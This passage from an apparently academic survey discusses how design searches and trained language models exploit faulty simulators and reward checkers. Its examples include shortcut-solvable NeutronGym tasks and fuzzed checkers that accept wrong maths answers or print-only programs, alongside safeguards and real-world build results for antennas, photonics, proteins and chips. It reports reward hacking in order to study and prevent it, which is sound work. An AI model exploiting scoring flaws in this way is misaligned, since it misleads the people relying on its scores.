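where Φ is the brightness of the source, A the monitor's area, Ω the range of directions it accepts and Δλ the range of wavelengths. The environment rejects any design more than 10% above this limit. When Ding and Do tried 56 extreme settings, the highest legitimate result was 1.6% above it, an excess they attribute to approximations in the source model and to random error. Random error can be much larger when few neutrons arrive. One sound design appeared to exceed the ceiling by 14% on a count of 250, but fell just below it when they traced ten times as many rays.

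Checking scores against an upper limit requires no reference design or list of known tricks, but it catches only impossible scores. NeutronGym uses this check for two of its six task families. In the other four, the goal is a beam that matches given measurements, so extra intensity does not raise the score. On the scattering instrument, the detector normally receives far less than the limit allows, so the check can miss a large false signal.

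### Probes that use no model

A set of tasks can have shortcuts even when the simulator and the score are sound. To look for them, Ding and Do run three kinds of probe, none of which uses a language model. The first applies the same settings to every task in a family. The second calculates the settings from numbers printed in the task description. The third, for families with a target to match, tries each task's solution on all the others.

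Ding and Do reject a family if any single setting might solve more than 20% of its tasks, judged by the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. A setting that solves 2 of 25 tasks has an observed rate of 8%, but its true rate could be as high as 23%, so the family fails. A setting that solves 19 of 150 has an observed rate of 12.7% and an upper limit of 18.0%, so the family passes. They acknowledge that the 20% threshold is a choice.

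The result also depends on how thorough the probe is. On the scattering instrument, a coarse grid of settings suggested that the best setting solved 12% of tasks, but the true best lay between the grid points and solved 51%.

Four of their own task designs failed:

| Rejected design | Shortcut | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of a neutron guide (a mirrored tube that carries the beam) | Beat a target set from a poor starting design | 80–93%, by untrained language models |
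| Repaired version of the guide | Copy two limits printed in the task | 96.3% |
| Scattering instrument, kept for evaluation only | Read the settings off the task description | 56.0% |
| First version of a bender (a curved guide that filters out short wavelengths) | Use any guide that filters almost nothing | 24.7% |

Without such probes, a high score on the repaired guide could be mistaken for evidence that a model has learned to design. Training raised a small language model's success rate on the guide from 18.0% to 98.7%, but on 150 tasks given to both, the copying rule solved 147 and the trained model solved 149.

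The bender exposed a weakness in the probes. Its best single setting solved 10.7% of tasks, well within the limit. But in about a quarter of the tasks, the hidden design that supplied the target filtered nothing, so any sufficiently transparent guide would match it. Different transparent guides solved different tasks, and none solved enough to exceed the limit. Ding and Do found the problem when they examined the designs that passed and saw that 141 passes used only 42 distinct designs. They could not turn this into an automatic rule, because the bender family they finally accepted had 63 distinct designs in 227 passes, a slightly lower proportion than the rejected one, for a legitimate physical reason. They describe a test for whole classes of shortcut as an open problem.

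An engineer who tests a stress simulator on a few bad brackets may miss errors that a search later exploits. Each test covers only one design, and the errors may lie in a region that contains none of the designs tested.

Fuzzing software tests a program on many more altered inputs than a person would think of, to see where it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to the checkers that score language models during training. The software altered answers in ways meant to confuse a checker, gave each one to a faulty checker and a stricter one, and recorded both verdicts. A mathematics checker that accepted the first number anywhere in the text passed 83% of wrong answers. Ray planted the faults and chose the alterations to trigger them, so we can infer little about ordinary checkers from these rates. A more informative result is that a search given only the score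 found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 trials with the mathematics checker.

Fuzzing also shows which repairs are worth making. One code checker accepted programs that only printed the expected text, and it passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the program to return the right value reduced this to 26, and hidden tests reduced it to zero. A low count can be misleading, though. An existing validator for structured data accepted none of 80 bad inputs, but only because it could not read any of them.

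Each generated answer was labeled right or wrong, so Ray could also count the wrong answers that both checkers accepted. A stress simulator is harder to test this way, because the correct result for an unusual bracket is often unknown and a stricter simulation might take hours for each design.

### Penalising disagreement and varying the simulator

A search can use several models at once and mark down designs on which they disagree. A common score for this is

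m(d) − k σ(d),

where m is the average of the models' predictions for design d, σ is their standard deviation, and k sets how heavily disagreement counts.

Suppose three models predict that a bracket with a thick rib will carry 980, 1,000 and 1,020 N, and that one with a thin rib will carry 900, 1,100 and 1,300 N. The averages are 1,000 and 1,100 N, so an ordinary search picks the thin rib. The standard deviations are 20 and 200 N. If the search instead scores each design by its average minus k standard deviations, k = 1 gives scores of 980 and 900, and the search picks the thick rib. With k = 0.25 the scores are 995 and 1,050, and it picks the thin rib. The engineer has to choose k, and the models' output gives little guidance. A high value keeps the search near familiar designs, where the models agree, and may reject a good new one.

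The penalty works only to the extent that disagreement reflects error. Surrogates fitted to the same simulations with different random starting values may disagree where data are scarce, but they will all reproduce any fault in those simulations.

Another approach randomly varies the parts of a single simulator that may be wrong. Nick Jakobi and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s to evolve robot controllers. In *Noise and the Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot that had to avoid obstacles or find a light. They ran the simulator with different levels of random noise, then loaded the controllers onto a real robot. Behaviour in simulation and reality matched best when the simulated noise was realistic. Too much noise can also cause a mismatch, because a controller can come to depend on noise that the real robot does not experience.

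In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (1997), Jakobi extended the idea from noisy sensors to the simulator's own faults. The designer decides which features of the simulation have a reliable counterpart in reality and varies the rest from trial to trial. A controller that relies on a varied feature scores well in some trials and badly in others, so selection disfavors it.

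For example, let a simulator's friction value be uncertain. Design A scores 100 if friction lies in a narrow band around the standard value and 20 otherwise, while design B scores 80 whatever the friction. At the standard value, A wins. If only one random draw in ten falls within the band, A's average is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28,

and B wins easily. Each candidate now needs several simulations instead of one, which may be affordable for a small robot but not for an aircraft wing.

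The method also requires someone to suspect which part of the simulator is wrong. An engineer who varies a bracket's metal strength and load by 10% will favour brackets with some safety margin. But if the simulator omits buckling, none of those runs will show whether a bracket would buckle.

### Short steps and a finer model

Engineers who have both a fast simulator and a slower, more accurate one can search with the fast one and use the slow one to decide how far to trust it. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998) describe such a method in *A trust-region framework for managing the use of approximation models in optimization*. The trust region is the set of designs close enough to the current one for the search to consider.

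The fast simulator s finds the best design d′ within the region around the current design d. The finer model F then tests d′, and the program compares the actual improvement with the predicted one:

r = [F(d′) − F(d)] / [s(d′) − s(d)].

If r is near 1, the fast simulator predicted well, so the search moves to d′ and may enlarge the region. If r is positive but small, the search usually still moves to d′ but shrinks the region. If r is zero or negative, it stays at d and shrinks the region.

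Suppose a search starts with a bracket whose rib is 4 mm thick and may change the thickness by up to 1 mm per step. The fast simulator, which omits buckling, predicts that a 3 mm rib will raise the score by 10 points. The finer model gives a gain of 9, so the ratio r is 0.9. The search accepts the change and raises the limit to 2 mm. The fast simulator then predicts that a 1.5 mm rib will add another 15 points. The finer model, which includes buckling, gives a loss of 15, so r is −1. The search rejects the thinner rib and tries again with a tighter limit. An ordinary search, without the finer model's check, would have accepted the 1.5 mm rib and continued from there.

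Alexandrov and colleagues also require the fast model to match the finer one in both value and slope at the current design. For a single dimension x, such as rib thickness, an engineer can achieve this by adding a correction:

s*(x) = s(x) + [F(d) − s(d)] + [F′(d) − s′(d)] (x − d),

where F′ and s′ are the slopes. Both models now agree at d and change at the same rate there, so for smooth functions the remaining error shrinks with the square of the step. Halving a short step roughly halves the predicted improvement but divides the error by four. If the slope is not zero, r therefore approaches 1 as the region shrinks, and the search can always find a step that the finer model confirms. Under suitable conditions it settles on a design that no small change would improve according to the finer model.

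This guarantee covers only the finer model, so it does not account for physics that model leaves out. The search may also stop at the best nearby design when a very different shape would be better. The slope correction needs smooth functions, which a pass/fail rule or a language model's rewrite of a program does not provide. Searches that rely on such rules or rewrites can still send promising candidates to a finer model before using them as parents, but without the mathematical guarantee.

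### Checking the winner with another model

After a search, the easiest check is to rerun the winning design under slightly different conditions. Ding and Do regraded 230 neutron designs that had passed, using three new sets of random numbers. Four-fifths passed all three times, but 5% failed every time. The failures clustered at the edge of the permitted tolerance, as expected if some designs had passed partly by luck.

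An engineer can check whether a deterministic simulator's score depends on the mesh by changing the mesh slightly and running the simulation again. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, where they used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to redesign a magnesium stent, a small tube of metal struts that a surgeon expands inside a narrowed blood vessel. They made the struts of four designs thinner by a thousandth of a millimetre, too little to matter, then regenerated the computer models and their meshes. The strain scores changed by at most 0.003, while the best design had improved the score by 0.052, so luck with the mesh could not explain the gain.

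Rerunning a simulator doesn't test its physics, so engineers need an independent model that the search has never used. In the stent project, the language model could set about 1,650 dimensions and had a budget of 15 simulations. The simulation used in the search expanded the stent and let it spring back, which took about two hours. The score was the 90th-percentile strain across the stent's 60 bends. One early design lowered this strain by 25%.

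A colleague then ran that design through a fuller model of deployment, which includes crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto its balloon. By the same kind of measure, the redesigned stent was 14% less strained than the original. Damage at its worst spot also began later in the expansion and was 63% lower at the end.

The 25% and 14% figures describe different situations, so the drop between them does not show how wrong the search model was. The search model starts with an uncrimped stent, so it omits the strain from crimping. The models also assume different magnesium alloys. The fuller model calculates damage and allows for metal that behaves differently when stretched and when compressed, and the search model does neither.

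An invented example shows how much the starting point alone can matter, even when the search model's figure for expansion is exactly right. If expansion causes a strain of 0.16 in the old design and 0.12 in the new one, the reduction is 25%. If crimping had already added 0.10 and 0.09 at the same places, the totals would be 0.26 and 0.21, a reduction of 19%.

The check does show that the redesign still has lower peak strain and damage than the original when the model includes physics that the search left out. It also revealed drawbacks that the search score could not show. Crimping took about 16% more force, and neighbouring bends touched when the stent was fully crimped. The redesign also spread the strain more widely, so 8.6% of its metal passed the threshold at which small voids begin to merge, compared with 7.0% of the original's. An engineer would have to judge whether the lower peak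 justifies this wider spread.

Starostina and colleagues checked only this design in the fuller model, not the final one, which came from a later run and lowered the search score by 32%. The fuller model took 17 hours to simulate the original stent and 39 to simulate the redesign, which is too long to use it throughout most searches.

A second score can also expose a fault during the search. For comparison, the team gave the original stent to Tosca, a commercial shape optimiser designed to reduce peak stress in the regions it may reshape. Tosca's own target fell by 39%, but the separate strain score improved by only 10% and then drifted. Strain had built up in small areas that Tosca was not allowed to change. In the worst element it reached 0.47, about 2.7 times the highest strain in the material data. The simulator holds stress constant beyond the end of those data, so a target based on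 stress does not rise as strain keeps growing. The team notes that an expert might well have got better results from Tosca with a different set-up.

Comparing models can even reveal errors in the model that people trust more. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had language-model agents build simulations of factories, in which parts move between machines and wait for them. One agent produced valid models in 93 of 108 attempts. An automatic check confirmed that each model could be built and run, but removing it made no detectable difference (24 of 27 models were valid with the check and 23 of 27 without it). The serious errors were in models that ran normally but gave wrong answers, and only comparison with reference models revealed all of them.

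In an industrial case, an agent used two tools to rebuild a published model of a robotised welding workshop. Comparing the models exposed an error in the published one, which experts had built. After Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira corrected the published model, the agent's models agreed with it to within 1%. Someone still had to trace the cause, because no one could tell from the disagreement alone which model was wrong.

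### Asking a language model to judge the simulator

Tracing every disagreement takes an engineer's time. Many searches already use a language model that can read the simulator's code, and this model might also be able to identify what the simulator omits and assess whether the omission matters. Hwang and colleagues tested this ability in 13 models with SIRIS, a set of 58 problems about systems that serve language models to many users.

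Each problem offers four designs and a simulator with one planted fault. For instance, the simulator may model data transfers as having separate network links when they share one. The problems come in 29 pairs. The two problems in a pair have the same designs, fault and simulator recommendation, but different workloads. The fault changes the simulator's predictions for both workloads but makes its recommendation wrong for only one. A model that always follows the recommendation, or always rejects it, cannot solve both problems.

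Each model attempted every pair of problems three times, for a total of 87 attempts per model. GPT-6 Astra solved both problems in 79 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65. Every other model solved both in fewer than half of its attempts. Nearly all the models chose correctly almost every time when the simulator was unaltered, so the difficulty was in judging the fault.

About a quarter of the answers that correctly named the fault still chose the wrong design. Across all the models, there were 319 of these errors. In 190, the model kept a recommendation that the fault had made wrong. In 102, it abandoned one that was still right, and in 27 it rejected a wrong recommendation but picked another wrong design. When the two best models made errors, they mostly abandoned a recommendation that was still right because they gave a real fault too much weight. In a design search, this would be a false rejection.

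Telling a model to read the simulator's code and compare it with the system's description had mixed effects. GPT-5.6 Sol named the fault in 166 of 174 answers, up from 112 without the instruction. It corrected 59 bad recommendations instead of 34, but kept 60 good ones instead of 76. Overall, it solved 40 pairs instead of 30. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also found many more faults but solved only two more pairs. A model could infer from the instruction that something is wrong, which may explain some of the lost good recommendations.

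A more specific instruction for judging whether an error changes a ranking looks promising. In a smaller experiment, Hwang and colleagues asked models to consider whether the fault affected all the designs equally and whether there was evidence that it overturned the leader's advantage. The number of pairs solved rose from 31 to 37 of 60, and from 30 to 37 in a second batch.

These results may not carry over fully to engineering. The problems cover one field, with one planted fault at a time, and the language models could find each fault by comparing the code with a written description. A bracket simulator may have several interacting faults, and its description may omit the same physics as its code. The correct answers also come from a simulator, the version without the planted fault. Hwang and colleagues compared some designs on real processors, but the design that gave the fastest first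 response there was already the top choice under both versions of the simulator. Nobody has yet shown in this setting that a language model improved a real system by rejecting its simulator's results.

### Errors that the models share

Several of these safeguards compare one model with another, so they depend on the models making different errors. Let y be a design's true performance, c the error that two simulators share, and e₁ and e₂ the errors that each makes alone:

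s₁ = y + c + e₁ and s₂ = y + c + e₂.

Their disagreement is

s₁ − s₂ = e₁ − e₂.

The shared error, c, cancels out of the comparison, however large it is. Averaging more simulators of the same kind would reduce their separate errors but not c.

The bracket with a 1.5 mm rib buckles at about 560 N, but two simulators from different companies might predict 1,000 and 980 N if neither models buckling. Both would be wrong by more than 400 N, and their close agreement, within 2%, would not reveal the error. A penalty for disagreement would hardly lower this bracket's score. It could even lead the search to choose the bracket, by lowering the scores of sound designs on which the simulators differ more.

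NeutronGym's simulations leave out gravity, background radiation and the imperfections of real detectors. A neutron with a wavelength of 6 ångströms travels at about 660 metres per second, so it falls roughly 0.4 mm over a 6-metre flight between pinholes. That hardly matters for a pinhole 20 mm in radius, but the smallest pinhole allowed has a radius of 1 mm. New random numbers, more rays and the probes without a model would all miss this error, because they would still give results for an instrument without gravity.

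Models can also share an error because the same person or program built them. In the welding workshop, one agent built the models in both tools from the same specification. If it had misread a rule about how parts move, it could have made the same mistake in both. The published model gave a more independent comparison because other people had built it. Even separate teams can share an error, as those at the drag workshops did with the excess lift near the wing's rear edge.

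A second model is therefore most useful when engineers choose it for the physics it adds. The fuller stent model could have overturned the result because it included crimping and damage, which the search model lacked. Another program solving the search model's equations for the same alloy could have caught a coding mistake, but not an error from omitting crimping. Before relying on agreement between models, engineers can list what each one leaves out and look for items on both lists. For the bracket, this would identify buckling only if someone thought to list it. Otherwise, a load test on one finished bracket would still reveal the error.

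## How designs that passed their verifiers performed when built

A load test can reveal an error that every available simulator shares, but many searches end without one. Starostina and colleagues, for example, tested their stent only in simulation. But teams in several fields have built and measured the winning designs. The results range from an antenna that flew on a NASA mission to protein designs, most of which fail in the laboratory.

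### An evolved antenna in orbit

In March 2006, NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission with an antenna that an evolutionary algorithm had designed. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes the first round of the work. The algorithm bent wires into four identical arms, which had to fit inside a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide. At angles of 40 to 80 degrees from its axis, the antenna needed a gain of at least 0 dBic, which means it had to send at least as much power in those directions as a reference antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

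The verifier was NEC4, a program that simulates the electromagnetic behaviour of wire antennas. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, so simulating all of it for every candidate would have taken too long. During the search, the team treated the surface under the antenna as an infinite metal plane. They then simulated the resulting designs on a plane the size and shape of the satellite's top.

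In one of their two algorithms, Lohn and colleagues also allowed for errors in simulation and fabrication. They set the target gain at 0.5 dBic, 12% more power than required. They simulated each design several times with small random changes to its joint angles and wire thickness and kept the worst score, so an antenna that worked only with perfectly bent wires would have scored badly.

The team built the best antenna from each algorithm. After tests in a chamber that absorbs stray radio waves, they reported that one of them, ST5-3-10, met every performance requirement. Yet one measurement was slightly outside its limit. The voltage standing wave ratio, V, shows how much power an antenna reflects back towards the transmitter. The reflected share is

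((V − 1) / (V + 1))².

An antenna at the limit of 1.2 wastes 0.8% of the power at the transmitting frequency, and one at the limit of 1.5 wastes 4% at the receiving frequency, so slightly exceeding either limit wastes very little more. Lohn and colleagues blamed a mismatch in the test equipment. For this one requirement, the claim of full compliance relied on their prediction that the antenna would comply once they corrected the mismatch.

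ST5-3-10 never flew because NASA changed the satellites' orbit, and the antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40 degrees of its axis. Designs with four symmetrical arms couldn't meet this requirement because the signals from the arms cancel along the axis. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006), in *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms*, explain that the team switched to a single arm and gave up branching wires, which they had struggled to build precisely enough. This was a specification gap, because the simulator's scores didn't account for how hard branching antennas would be to make.

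For the new search, the team raised the target gain to 2 dBic over the angles where the requirement was 0 dBic, a margin of 58% in power. They had a new antenna in less than a month. Chamber tests confirmed that it met the revised requirements, and this is the design that flew.

A contractor had meanwhile designed an antenna for the same mission by ordinary methods. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, call this parallel effort fortunate, since few searches have such a direct comparison. On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas together achieved 38% efficiency, one contractor antenna paired with one evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the contractor had aimed for high gain at low elevations, which the mission's managers wanted, and had accepted weaker performance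 elsewhere.

An antenna can also meet a minimum gain requirement when the simulator is inaccurate. If NEC4 predicted 2 dBic and the real antenna reached only 0.5, the antenna would still pass. The team's antenna element for a later NASA relay satellite, which had to reach 15 dBic along its axis, provides better evidence of simulator accuracy. Hornby and colleagues built the best design and found that laboratory results matched the simulation well, though "well" doesn't specify the size of the error.

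Wire antennas suit simulation unusually well. Physicists know the equations for electric and magnetic fields, and doubling the current in a metal wire doubles the field it produces. The simulator doesn't need the approximate turbulence models that caused much of the trouble when air separated from a wing. The shape is also easy to reproduce. The wavelength at the transmitting frequency is 3.5 cm, so a wire 0.1 mm out of place is off by only 0.3% of a wavelength.

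### Photonic devices and the printed shape

Photonic chips guide light through patterns of silicon. In inverse design, a person specifies how much light should reach each output, and a gradient optimiser finds a pattern that achieves this. The verifier solves the electromagnetic field equations for the pattern as drawn, but fabrication rounds the corners, closes some of the smallest holes and etches edges slightly too far or not far enough. The wavelength inside the silicon is about 450 nanometres (nm), so a 10 nm error in an edge's position is about 2% of a wavelength.

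How much this matters depends on the design. Suppose a device sends light along two paths and needs the two beams to arrive in step. If an etching error changes one path's refractive index by Δn over a length L, the beams fall out of step by

φ = 2π Δn L / λ,

where λ is the wavelength in air, and the output falls to cos²(φ/2) of its full value. With an index error of 0.01, a path of 3 micrometres and a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, the output is still 99.6%. If the light bounces back and forth so that it covers the path ten times, the output falls to 67%. An optimiser that sees only the ideal pattern has no reason to avoid the second kind of device, and may prefer it because repeated reflections do a lot in a small space.

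In *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact and broadband on-chip wavelength demultiplexer*, Piggott, Lu and colleagues (2015) built a device 2.8 micrometres square that sends two wavelengths to different outputs. It worked, with a measured loss of about 2 decibels, which means roughly 63% of the light reached the right output.

Two years later, some of the same researchers built manufacturing limits into the search. *Fabrication-constrained nanophotonic inverse design* (Piggott, Petykiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an optimiser that cannot draw curves with a radius below 100 nm, a size that a typical silicon photonics process can reproduce. The team made a device that splits light three ways and measured an average loss of 0.64 decibels, so about 86% of the light got through. That is 23 percentage points more than in the earlier device, but some of the difference may come from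 the easier task, since splitting a beam is easier than separating wavelengths. Measuring the limit's benefit would require designing and building the same device with and without it.

Engineers can also simulate each pattern with its edges moved slightly in and slightly out, and score the worst version, much as the ST5 team did with bent wires. Either method somewhat lowers the simulated performance of the pattern as drawn. But a search that tests only the drawn pattern would choose a device that scores 95% as drawn and 70% as made over one that scores 90% and 88%, even though the second is better when built.

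### Protein binders and learned verifiers

For proteins, the verifier is often a surrogate, such as the structure predictor AlphaFold 2. These predictors are trained on known proteins to predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and they give a confidence score for each prediction. One use is in designing binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, for instance to block a receptor on a cell. Designers keep a candidate if the prediction shows it attached to the target in the intended position with high confidence. They then make the protein and measure whether it attaches.

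Earlier searches relied mainly on Rosetta, a program that estimates the energy between atoms. In *Design of protein-binding proteins from the target structure alone*, Cao, Coventry and colleagues (2022) used it to design binders for 12 targets. They tested 15,000 to 100,000 designs per target, and usually fewer than 1% bound. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023) found that filtering such designs with a structure predictor raised the success rate nearly tenfold.

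Generators improved at the same time as filters. In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) tested 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19% of the designs bound. The improvement over Rosetta came partly from the new generator and partly from the filter, so it doesn't measure the filter's effect alone.

A search can exploit these predictors too. When researchers let a search adjust sequences directly to raise their AlphaFold 2 scores, the resulting proteins scored well but mostly clumped together when bacteria produced them. In *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) kept the predicted shapes and used a different program to write new sequences for them. Of 96 such proteins, 73 dissolved properly and 50 also assembled as intended. The shapes had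 therefore been largely sound, and much of the failure came from sequences fitted too closely to one predictor.

*One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that uses AlphaFold 2 to guide its search. Another program then rewrites each design's sequence outside the contact surface. To avoid relying only on the score that guided the search, BindCraft checks each design with a version of AlphaFold 2 that was not trained on pairs of proteins, and with Rosetta's physical scores. Between 10% and 100% of designs bound, depending on the target, with an average of about 46%.

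Those rates come from the method's own developers. Overath, Rygaard and colleagues (2025) collected results more widely in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*. Of 3,766 designs for 15 targets, 11.6% bound. Someone had judged all of these designs worth making, so the nearly nine in ten that didn't bind were, in practice, false passes. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the targets differ, as does the strength of binding that counts as success.

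A filter this unreliable can still be very useful. If each design has an 11.6% chance of binding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 will bind is

1 − 0.884²⁰ ≈ 92%.

A laboratory can make and test 20 small proteins at once, so a search can succeed even if most of them fail. But failures tend to cluster, because on a difficult target the predictor may be wrong about every design for the same reason. Testing 20 designs is then hardly better than testing one. A protein that binds may also fail as a drug for reasons the predictor does not assess, such as the immune system's response to it.

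### AI-optimised circuits in production chips

Several companies say that automated search designed or arranged parts of chips that were sent for manufacture. Google says this of its AI chips, whose layouts are at the centre of the macro-placement dispute. NVIDIA said in 2022 that its Hopper graphics processor contains nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed by a learning program. Synopsys announced in 2023 that customers had sent the first 100 commercial designs made with its AI tool, DSO.ai, for manufacture.

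Customers run programs on Google's and NVIDIA's chips every day, so outsiders know that the finished products work. This shows that circuits from a search can be fit for manufacture. It doesn't show how many generated layouts the engineers rejected or altered, or how the chips would have performed with layouts drawn by people. The Synopsys figure is weaker evidence because it counts designs sent to a factory, not chips that worked.

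In some of these searches, a verifier error could do only limited damage. NVIDIA's program arranged the internal steps of adders and similar circuits, and it could choose only among arrangements that calculate the right answer. Wrong estimates of speed and size could lead to a slow or bulky adder, but not one that adds incorrectly. Similarly, moving a memory block during macro placement doesn't change what the circuit is meant to calculate. These successes are therefore weak evidence that verifiers are reliable in searches that rewrite a chip's logic.

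### How often ordinary chips work the first time

To judge a chip from an automated search, we need to know how often other chips work at the first attempt. Since 2007, Siemens and the Wilson Research Group have surveyed engineers on how many spins, or passes through manufacture, a chip needed before production. For about 20 years, roughly 30% of projects needed only one. By 2022 the share had fallen to 24%, according to Siemens' *Part 12* (2023). It then fell to 14.4% in 2024 and 5% in the latest survey, as Siemens' Harry Foster reports in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

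The long decline may be less steep than these figures suggest. Siemens recruited participants from industry lists until 2022 and through a commercial sample provider from 2024, and it warns in *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) against treating the two periods as equivalent. Its accounts of the 2024 survey also differ. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample from several acquired industry lists.

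The figures for 2024 and 2026 are easier to compare. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, 320 of whom worked on custom chips and the rest on reprogrammable ones. If those 320 were a random sample and all answered the question, the margin of error on the 5% would be about 2.4 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. A change in who took part could explain some of it, since participation was particularly strong among people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

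Chipmakers sometimes expect to need a second spin. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes a Synopsys executive who says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, or passes after the first. A company in a hurry may send a chip to the factory with known faults so that its programmers have something to work with.

SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that in the 2022 survey, the most common reasons chips failed on the first build were errors in the chip's logic, followed by problems with analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield. Another SemiWiki article attributes about half of the failures to logic or functional flaws. Siemens traced these flaws mainly to design errors, and also to specifications that were wrong, incomplete or changed during the project. Clarke reported in *Survey shows continued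 decline in first-time-right IC design* that problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were growing by 2024. In 2026, engineers also named firmware, the software built into a chip, as a cause. Foster stresses that the survey doesn't establish why first-time success has fallen.

Nearly all of these chips had passed the rule check, the comparison with the schematic and timing analysis before manufacture. The survey therefore shows how much the standard checks miss when experienced engineers use them on their own work. It doesn't measure how well generated designs perform, because people designed most of the chips.

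A layout checker could not have caught the largest group of failures. If an engineer misreads the specification and designs a memory controller that returns old data when two requests arrive together, the layout can still pass, because every wire has a legal width and the schematic it is compared with contains the same mistake. The checker also can't detect firmware errors, because firmware isn't part of the layout. Better rules or lithography simulation could, however, prevent some of the yield losses, and more accurate simulators could catch many of the power and clocking faults.

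Even thorough logic tests miss some failures. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips that fail when their blocks interact under real conditions, even though each block is correct and the formal proofs pass. For example, a power controller may correctly switch off an idle block while the firmware, following its own specification, waits for that block to reply. The chip then freezes, even though each part passes its own tests.

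The sheer number of requirements also keeps first-time success low. If a chip has 3,000 features and each works with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

So the success rate can be 5% even when the checks are right about almost every individual feature. The same applies to automated search. If a search designs one block of a chip, the chip can still fail because of any other block, and a working chip is only weak evidence that the search's verifier was accurate.

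### Who chose the designs, and which results appeared

Most of the successes above were reported by the people who designed the method, and successes are more likely to be published than failures. Suppose 20 teams each build a design and six of the designs work. If all six successful teams publish but only three of the other 14 do, the published success rate will be 67% when the real one is 30%. The true success rates for antennas and photonic devices are unknown. The protein figures are less prone to this bias because laboratories test dozens of designs together and usually report how many failed.

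Experts also chose what to build. Hornby and colleagues ran their first search many times and picked the best antenna from all the runs. They had chosen the antenna's general form beforehand, and they dropped the branching designs after trying to make one. Their success is stronger evidence for a simulator used by antenna experts than for a search whose top-scoring design is built without expert review.

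### Why prediction held in some fields

The antenna was easier to build as predicted than the photonic devices, mainly because the finished object more closely matched the one in the simulation. Their verifiers were based on nearly the same physics, so the equations alone can't explain the difference. The ST5 team could bend a wire to within a small fraction of a wavelength and had included imperfect bends when scoring its designs. A photonic search that ignores etching is in effect testing a device that nobody can make. Limits on the drawn shapes help by keeping the search to patterns the factory can reproduce.

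Protein designs are harder to verify because nobody can calculate a protein's behaviour from exact equations quickly enough for a search. The predictor instead relies on patterns in known proteins, and its errors are worst for sequences that a search has fitted to that predictor. Designers compensate by checking with a second model and testing many candidates. A verifier that is wrong nine times in ten can still be useful to a laboratory that tests many small samples, but not to an aerospace company that can afford to build only one full-size wing.

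Individual chip-design tools are often very accurate, and failures come largely from properties that no tool checked. The safest results come from searches that can change a circuit's speed, size or position but not its function. A search that can also change the function needs tests of the whole chip running its real software, and the first-silicon figures suggest that even experienced teams rarely make those tests complete.

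Margins mattered in every field where engineers could set them. The target was half a decibel above the requirement in the first ST5 search and two decibels above it in the second, so the simulator could be noticeably wrong without causing a failure. When a search pushes a design right up to its limit, as the bracket search does with weight, even a small simulator error can cause a failure.
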